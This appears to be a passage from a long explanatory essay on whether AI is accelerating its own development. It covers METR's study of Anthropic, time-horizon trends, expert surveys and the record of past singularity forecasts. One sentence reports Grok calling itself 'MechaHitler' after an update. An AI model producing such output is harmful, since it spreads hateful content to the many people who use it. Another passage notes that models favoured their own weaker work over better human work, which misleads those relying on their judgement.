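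In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in *Noema* magazine, O'Sullivan is more concerned with power. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his observation that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. He warns that once the public accepts AGI as inevitable, it stops asking whether anyone should build it. This argument holds even if the technical forecasts are correct, because people can decide not to build something that is possible.

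A lot of money is also at stake. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, compares the promises of superintelligence with those of fusion energy, where reaching utopia always requires one more round of investment. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that a report on Anthropic's accelerating progress came out shortly before the company's planned share offering, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. By his account, Anthropic had commissioned the report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and redacted the evidence METR found most useful.

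A financial interest doesn't show that a claim is false, but it is a good reason to want independent evidence, which redactions make harder to get. Each side can also point to a financial motive on the other. The investor Marc Andreessen accused executives who warn about AI of wanting regulations that would keep out competitors. Others who give the same warnings have less to gain. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 over his fears about the technology.

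In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that AI executives may have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argues that much of the political left has dismissed AI in this way and so has little to contribute to decisions about it.

Bender (2026), a linguist writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the marketing back to the term "artificial intelligence", which appeared in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project. Bender argues that the term lumps together unrelated programs for chess, translation and protein structure, and so suggests a single technology that can do everything. This objection was strong when a chess program could only play chess, but it is weaker now that one language model can translate, write software and discuss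 a diagnosis.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, suggests that the doubters' best-known alternative to the singularity story is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

### People and organisations set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out that alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades, even if the technology itself improves quickly.

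They divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption happens when people and firms decide to use the products, and diffusion happens when organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Benefits and harms come mostly from use, so faster invention has little effect if the later stages stay slow.

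In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated the last stage with the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, a change that a better motor alone could not have brought about.

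The need for real-world experience also limits how fast AI can improve. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because they had to gather experience on real roads, where mistakes could kill people. Narayanan thinks AI has largely exhausted what it can learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, slow adoption will slow the technology's development as well as its effects.

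In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. But the guide reports that use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. This supports their claim that products matter as much as methods. It also shows that a single update can remove a barrier that looks like slow human habit.

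For the same reason, recursive self-improvement worries them less than it worried Good. An AI that redesigned itself every night would still need a hospital's permission to treat anyone. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself.

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were giving more attention to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announced a new research organisation and put measuring it first on the agenda. They sort opinions by whether people take seriously AI's power to transform society and the obstacles to it. Many AI executives accept the power and ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. Defenders of existing professions and rules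 accept the obstacles and ignore the power. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously.

In medicine, for example, an enthusiast says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a defender of present arrangements replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow but ask how to make them faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations.

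The effect of an obstacle depends on whether it limits speed or quantity. Suppose a drug takes two years to discover and eight to test and approve. Instant discovery would bring it to patients only two years sooner. But if AI found ten times as many good candidates and hospitals could test them all at the same time, ten times as many drugs would arrive after eight years.

The forecast of decades is also in tension with the programme, because it assumes that institutions stay fairly slow, while the new organisation wants to reform them. Institutions can move quickly when they have to. In 2020, regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome. If reform succeeds, AI could behave like a normal technology and still change the world much faster than electricity did.

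### What the view predicts

In singularity accounts, AI's effects surge soon after its abilities do. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a widening gap between the two, so they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. This is consistent, but it means that people can't use the usual news about AI to test the view. Kapoor and Narayanan call its core "almost tautological", since hardly anyone denies that technologies have to spread before they matter. People can, however, test their claim that this spread will take decades.

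*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which automated research soon leads to superintelligence. When its team asked what 2027 would look like, these critics said it would be much like 2025. With 2027 a few weeks away, this seems roughly right for most people's daily lives but clearly wrong for research mathematicians.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect that AI will never do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits accuracy and people are already close to that limit. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project replies that human forecasters have kept improving for forty years, so the limit is unlikely to be exactly where they are now. Testing the prediction also requires a rule about which tools people may use. Kapoor and Narayanan count skill with tools, including AI, as part of human ability, and a team that may consult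 the best AI will rarely do much worse than that AI.

Kapoor and colleagues also predict a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves quickly, and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. The result is useful because most measures of self-improvement use checkable tasks. But it covers only particular agents in 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. If reviewers began accepting such papers, the main obstacle inside the labs would be disappearing.

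### Whether AI can bypass slow institutions

The AI Futures Project replies that Kapoor and Narayanan study the most cautious users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals have been slow to adopt official AI tools, and one widely sold program for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases. Meanwhile, doctors started using ChatGPT, which didn't require a hospital committee to approve a purchase. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

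Kapoor and Narayanan cite a different survey, by the American Medical Association, in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys asked different questions, so both could be right. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot has bypassed the institution, but the patient still waits for the same scan and operating theatre.

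A second reply is that an intelligence explosion needs very few adopters. AI companies are lightly regulated and skilled at using their own products, so they could automate their research even if no hospital adopted AI. The resulting superintelligence could then help remove other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* identifies this as the central disagreement. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI can progress only through repeated contact with the world.

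The AI Futures Project answers that AI needs so much experience only because it learns inefficiently. A teenager can learn to drive in ten or twenty hours, so the decades that self-driving cars took were not inevitable. This is a good reply about driving, but it doesn't work where the results themselves take years to appear. Nobody can observe how a pension reform affects people in old age until they are old, however quickly the observer learns. A superintelligence might predict the result from existing data, but people would have to trust the prediction before they acted on it.

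*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), written jointly by the two groups named in its title, describes their remaining disagreement. The first group expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and the second expects gradual improvement. Both could be partly right, because harm can spread faster than benefit. One reckless company can cause harm overnight. In 2025, for example, an update led Grok, the chatbot on X, to call itself "MechaHitler", and after a brief withdrawal millions of people went back to asking it questions. A new cure, by contrast, helps most patients only after thousands of cautious hospitals have adopted it.

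## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The AI Futures Project's case against Kapoor and Narayanan depends on what happens inside a few companies. Until recently, outsiders knew little beyond what those companies chose to publish. In autumn 2026, METR, which evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up its own development at Anthropic, and several other groups published their own measurements.

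### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a rate near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

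The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have accelerated more than its rivals.

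METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up, but it thinks other factors contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. People were still doing the central work, with a lot of help from AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

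Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. The claim that progress sped up is therefore better supported in public than the claim that AI was the main cause. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from the companies it studies. METR does, however, need their permission to examine internal information.

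Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The company was less certain in a confidential version, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold.

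In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. An expectation is enough under the policy, but a forecast in a filing used partly to warn investors about risks is weak evidence of what AI had already done. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the observed progress had already crossed the threshold.

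### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model managed about an hour, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. On this measure too, progress has become roughly twice as fast.

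AI progress may also have sped up because of a better training method, which could double the pace once even if people invented it without any help from AI. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so developers can train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Progress did not speed up in the same way on another test, which developers had not targeted with this training, although there were too few data to be sure.

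The trend holds up well to criticism. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon might really be 12 hours or 62, but it would still be growing about as fast.

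Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly evenly with each multiple of task length. The early part of the time-horizon curve may therefore exaggerate progress, while the recent part, where horizons are measured in hours, is more trustworthy.

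### Choosing what to do

Research requires deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as completing long tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill by giving eight open-ended AI research tasks to AI models and 24 recruited experts. The models and experts designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

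The result matters because computing power is the most disputed bottleneck in the case for an intelligence explosion. Needing half as many experiments helps a researcher as much as having twice as many chips. But eight tasks are a small sample, and because the test supplied the research question, it didn't measure the ability to choose one that will still seem important in two years, which takes longer to test.

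Other results suggest that AI is worse at that kind of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Staff graded the work by hand against that standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two scored almost the same on Epoch's benchmark index. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop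 at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This weakness is especially serious in a system meant to improve itself, because it has to recognize when a new version is better. A model's preference doesn't matter where a computer can check the result, but in open-ended research a person still has to judge the versions, or the model may keep the wrong one.

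Epoch mostly analyses the AI industry, so its tasks don't measure the ability to train a model. An employer's standard is also demanding. A model that does 82% as well as an employee in a fraction of the time could save a researcher many hours, even if somebody had to correct its work. The study is strong evidence against full automation but much weaker evidence against a speed-up.

### Google and OpenAI

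Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above that trend, which Google credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

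In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements could both be true, because AI could be a major cause of progress without making it faster. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research labour to keep the same pace, and AI could supply that extra labour. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer work in mind, but until Google publishes figures for it, the October report is better evidence.

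OpenAI's view is closer to Anthropic's, but more cautious about the size of the effect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to grow more slowly than those measures of activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

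Figures from November show that AI agents help with some research tasks much more than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from real work undermine forecasts based on METR's tests. From benchmark scores, Naam estimated that the best AI should be able to complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That was 133 times OpenAI's own figure from real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

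That contrast arises partly because the 12-minute figure requires 80% reliability. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, their horizon at 50% reliability must be near two hours. Real requests may also include tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, two hours is far below 27 hours, which suggests that benchmark tasks are much tidier than a researcher's daily work. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This slow growth is a greater problem for the forecasts than the gap itself, since a constant gap would only delay the dates they predict.

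### Looking for acceleration in the economy

If AI were setting off runaway economic growth, it should eventually show up in national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what signs to look for. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other things.

One test is whether consumers replace ordinary goods with digital ones as computing gets cheaper. If they do, a growing share of spending would go to the fastest-growing part of the economy, and overall growth would speed up. But if people still want haircuts and nursing care, digital goods shrink as a share of spending as their prices fall, and slower-growing industries limit overall growth.

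On the production side, if machines can easily replace workers, companies can keep adding machines without running short of people to operate them. Productivity growth should then accelerate, capital should grow faster than output, and owners of capital should receive a rising share of income. Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Capital's share of income was rising, as an approaching singularity would require, but too slowly for one to arrive for many decades.

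The latest American figures are similar. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, which Axios attributed partly to investment in AI. But building a data centre adds to economic output whether or not the AI inside it is useful. Output per hour worked is a better test, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a rate at which it would take 33 years to double. Growth of 2.1% is about the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range over the previous two years.

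Capital's rising share of income looks more like a sign of an approaching singularity, but it is weak evidence without faster productivity growth. Nordhaus's model predicts that labour's share will fall if machines are replacing workers. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, and the International Business Times reported that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But labour's share has drifted downwards since the 1970s, long before useful AI, and rising profits can have many causes.

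A speed-up in the laboratories could take years to appear in these figures. If AI saved a fifth of the labour in a tenth of the economy, output per hour would rise by about 2%. Spread over five years, that adds only 0.4 percentage points a year, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary period of good growth. Companies also spend time and money reorganising before they see any benefit, as factory owners did with electricity. Some achievements add almost nothing to measured output, such as the 722 mathematical papers that an OpenAI model wrote.

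The speed-up might also never reach the wider economy. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* argues that writing code faster doesn't deliver software much faster if the team still has to agree what to build, review the code and test it. National statistics are therefore a poor early sign of a speed-up. They are more useful for testing the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, which they don't support so far.

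### One doubling or a runaway

If progress has doubled in speed and stays at the new speed, progress that would have taken ten years will take five. Laws or safety research that needed the full ten years would fall behind. But this would not be an intelligence explosion, which requires the speed to keep rising.

The table compares three possible futures in which AI progress starts at twice its old speed. In the first, the speed stays constant. In the second, it doubles every calendar year. In the third, it doubles each time AI advances by what used to take two years, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

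| Time from now | Speed stays doubled | Speed doubles every year | Speed doubles with progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years of progress | 2 | 2 |
| 18 months | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 21 months | 3.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 years | 4 | 6 | infinite |
| 3 years | 6 | 14 | no meaningful value |

The three futures are identical for the first year. METR's finding covers about a year of faster progress, so it can't by itself show which of them will happen.

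The few published scores could also fit a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone could reflect a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in speed. Scores for unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted them and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted quite well. On that reading, part of the measured doubling was a one-time gain, though progress is still faster than it was.

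Cotra's view is more alarming because researchers would need so much help to double the overall speed of progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Training computing power has not been growing any faster, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast, which is the square of the increase in algorithmic progress. If computing has a weight of two-thirds, as in Epoch AI's earlier analysis, the increase must be cubed instead, which gives 8 to 27 times.

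Cotra settles on a roughly tenfold speed-up and notes that Anthropic's employees informally estimate twelvefold. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a firmer number, eight times as many lines of code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If coding were half of a researcher's job, doing it eight times as fast would make the whole job only 1.8 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to help with nearly everything, including reading, planning and interpreting results.

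Cotra's reasoning also implies that a steady doubling is harder to maintain than it sounds, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. If AI made researchers ten times as fast and then stopped improving, progress would jump and then gradually slow down again. AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new speed, and grow faster still for runaway progress. Whether it does depends on the returns to research, which the r model is meant to measure.

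In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the study made him much more confident that AI will soon take over AI research, but only moderately more confident that this will lead to runaway progress. The doubling happened without faster growth in computing power, which counts against the strictest theories of a computing bottleneck. Chips could still become the limit later, when far more AI labour is competing for them. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast even without a runaway, and thinks society couldn't cope with that either.

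Several measurements would help distinguish a lasting doubling in the rate of AI progress from a runaway, in which progress keeps accelerating. Anthropic's index would point to a runaway if progress in 2027 were three or four times the old rate rather than still about twice it. The doubling time of METR's time horizon would also have to keep shrinking, because a constant 3.6 months is ordinary exponential growth. Researchers could track how much computing power a model needs to reach a fixed score, which separates better software from bigger budgets.

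The most informative test would measure the feedback directly. A company could give similar teams the same chips and research problems, but let one team use this year's AI and another last year's. Repeating the trial with each new generation would show whether each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the last. METR found it difficult to repeat its own trial because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, but those programmers might accept an older model. Only the companies could run this test on their best unreleased systems, and outsiders would learn from it only if the companies published the results.

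## How well the forecasts have done

People have been predicting superhuman machines for more than sixty years, so some of the predicted dates have passed. I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, each named a date.

### Dates for thinking machines

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Date given | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
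| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | Twentieth century | Did not happen |
| Moravec | 1988 | Enough computing power for human-level AI | Before 2010 | Happened, on his estimate of the power needed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI | By 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
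| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good's forecast is the only clear failure in the table. He claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built by 2000, so one miss doesn't prove his odds were wrong, but nobody was close to building one by then.

Moravec's first forecast was right about hardware. He estimated the brain's power at about ten trillion calculations per second, and a Japanese supercomputer passed that figure in 2002. Human-level AI did not follow. The hardware trend was a poor guide to when anyone would know how to use that computing power.

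The period Vinge predicted ends in four years, and people may find it hard to agree on whether he was right. AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, yet it still does much ordinary work less well than a good employee. Vinge gave no test for deciding whether such a machine is more intelligent than a human.

In 2002 Kurzweil agreed to a test that would have a clear result. He bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Among other conditions, the machine must convince two of three judges that it is human after each has questioned it for two hours. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but their conversations lasted only five minutes. Kurzweil has a good chance of winning.

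Four famous forecasters are not a fair sample. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing to* (2012) and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. A date in that range is close enough to interest people, but the forecaster can't be proved wrong for years. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 fitted this pattern when he published *The Singularity Is Near*, 24 years before that date. But he has kept the date as it has come closer, unlike forecasters who keep predicting success in twenty years.

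### Two scorings of Kurzweil

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust his later dates. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He marked 115 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, meaning they came true within a year or two. Together these make up 86%. He marked 17 as partly correct and three as wrong.

Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 and published the results in 2013. Of their 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 43% were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers could not decide on the rest.

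Much of the gap comes from what each side counted as success. The book predicted, for example, that people in 2009 would create most of their text by dictating it to a computer. A grader could give this partial credit because dictation software worked reasonably well by then, or call it false because nearly everyone was still typing. Kurzweil, who was grading his own predictions, also gave credit for those that came true slightly late.

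The volunteers' figure is more believable, and it is respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead. But neither score reflects how hard each prediction was. In 1999, predicting that computers would get smaller was easier than predicting that people would talk to them. Without rival forecasts of the same events, nobody can tell whether Kurzweil's curves gave him an advantage.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's predictions for 2019. Volunteers judged about a quarter true or weakly true and more than half plainly false. Some predictions were just early. For example, Kurzweil expected people in 2019 to be starting relationships with automated companions and teachers, which would have seemed a poor prediction that year but seems a good one now. He tends to misjudge how soon people will use a technology, and his 2045 forecast depends heavily on that because it requires people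 to connect their brains to computers.

### What the experts expected

Surveys don't depend on one person's judgement, but they have other problems. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups taken in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents thought superintelligence would probably follow within thirty years, but gave only a 10% chance that it would arrive within two, so most of them did not expect a sudden explosion.

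Fisher and Severini suspected bias because most respondents came from the pollsters' own conferences. The bias seems to have been real but modest. The median date for even odds was 2040 among people at the AGI conference and 2050 among researchers chosen for being highly cited. But only 29 of the 100 researchers chosen replied, and those who found the subject silly may have been the least likely to do so.

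Katja Grace and colleagues asked about the intelligence explosion directly in a larger survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They contacted researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They described an argument that once AI does nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

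| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the researchers who answered the survey doubted the argument about what would follow if AI did the research, and 29% favoured it. Only about a fifth of those contacted replied, and knowing how to train a neural network doesn't make someone an authority on how research speeds up. The answers also predate large language models, but AI's success since then doesn't show that the doubters were wrong, because the question was about what would happen once AI did the research.

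Small changes in wording can shift expert forecasts by decades. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers, who gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour instead, the median date was more than 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The two questions are not identical, but the difference between them seems too small to justify a gap of seven decades. Many respondents probably had no settled view before they were asked.

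In the newest survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a standing panel in April and May. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a system to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and to cost no more than five times as much as they do.

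The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures reach a 50% chance of AGI in about 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5% (80% × 62.5% = 50%).

These answers are also predictions about what the panel will say. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how easily such predictions can be confused with predictions about AI progress itself. An earlier question asked what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress, and the published text presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress. Forecasters can all expect 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" without any of them thinking that rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening.

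The experts of 2026 named a date no earlier than the experts of 2012 did, despite the advances in AI since then, partly because the new definition sets a much higher standard than the performance of a typical worker. Cautious forecasts can also go out of date quickly. The median expert on the 2026 panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

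### Eighteen months of surprises

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider set of recent forecasts with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

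| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution by AI of a major open maths problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Task length at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
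| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most, so his misses on the two tests understate how far off other people were. The most striking error was about mathematics. More than a thousand researchers answered that survey in December 2024, and their forecast was 28 years too late for an event that happened less than two years afterwards.

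Todd attributes his errors to two ordinary mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he forecast a rate between the new trend and the old one. He also misread test scores. When ability grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled is an early sign of much larger gains.

The forecasters expected a fast trend to slow down, and someone who simply extended it would have done better. The accelerating-change school complains about this kind of failure. It differs from the kind Vinge predicts, in which the future becomes unforeseeable because minds greater than ours have taken over.

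The six wrong forecasts are also less independent than they look in a table. Faster progress in AI raised both the test scores and the revenue, so all six may reflect one mistake. Most forecasters were right about wider economic effects, expecting little change in output or employment by now.

Shortly before, forecasters had also erred in the other direction, expecting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the *AI 2027* scenario, which they had helped to write. They found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to roughly 75%. They had expected AI to score 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. Revenue, however, grew faster than the scenario assumed. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, whereas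 the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion.

There is also reason to doubt that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions and had graded five by September. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that it would write 90% of code by then.

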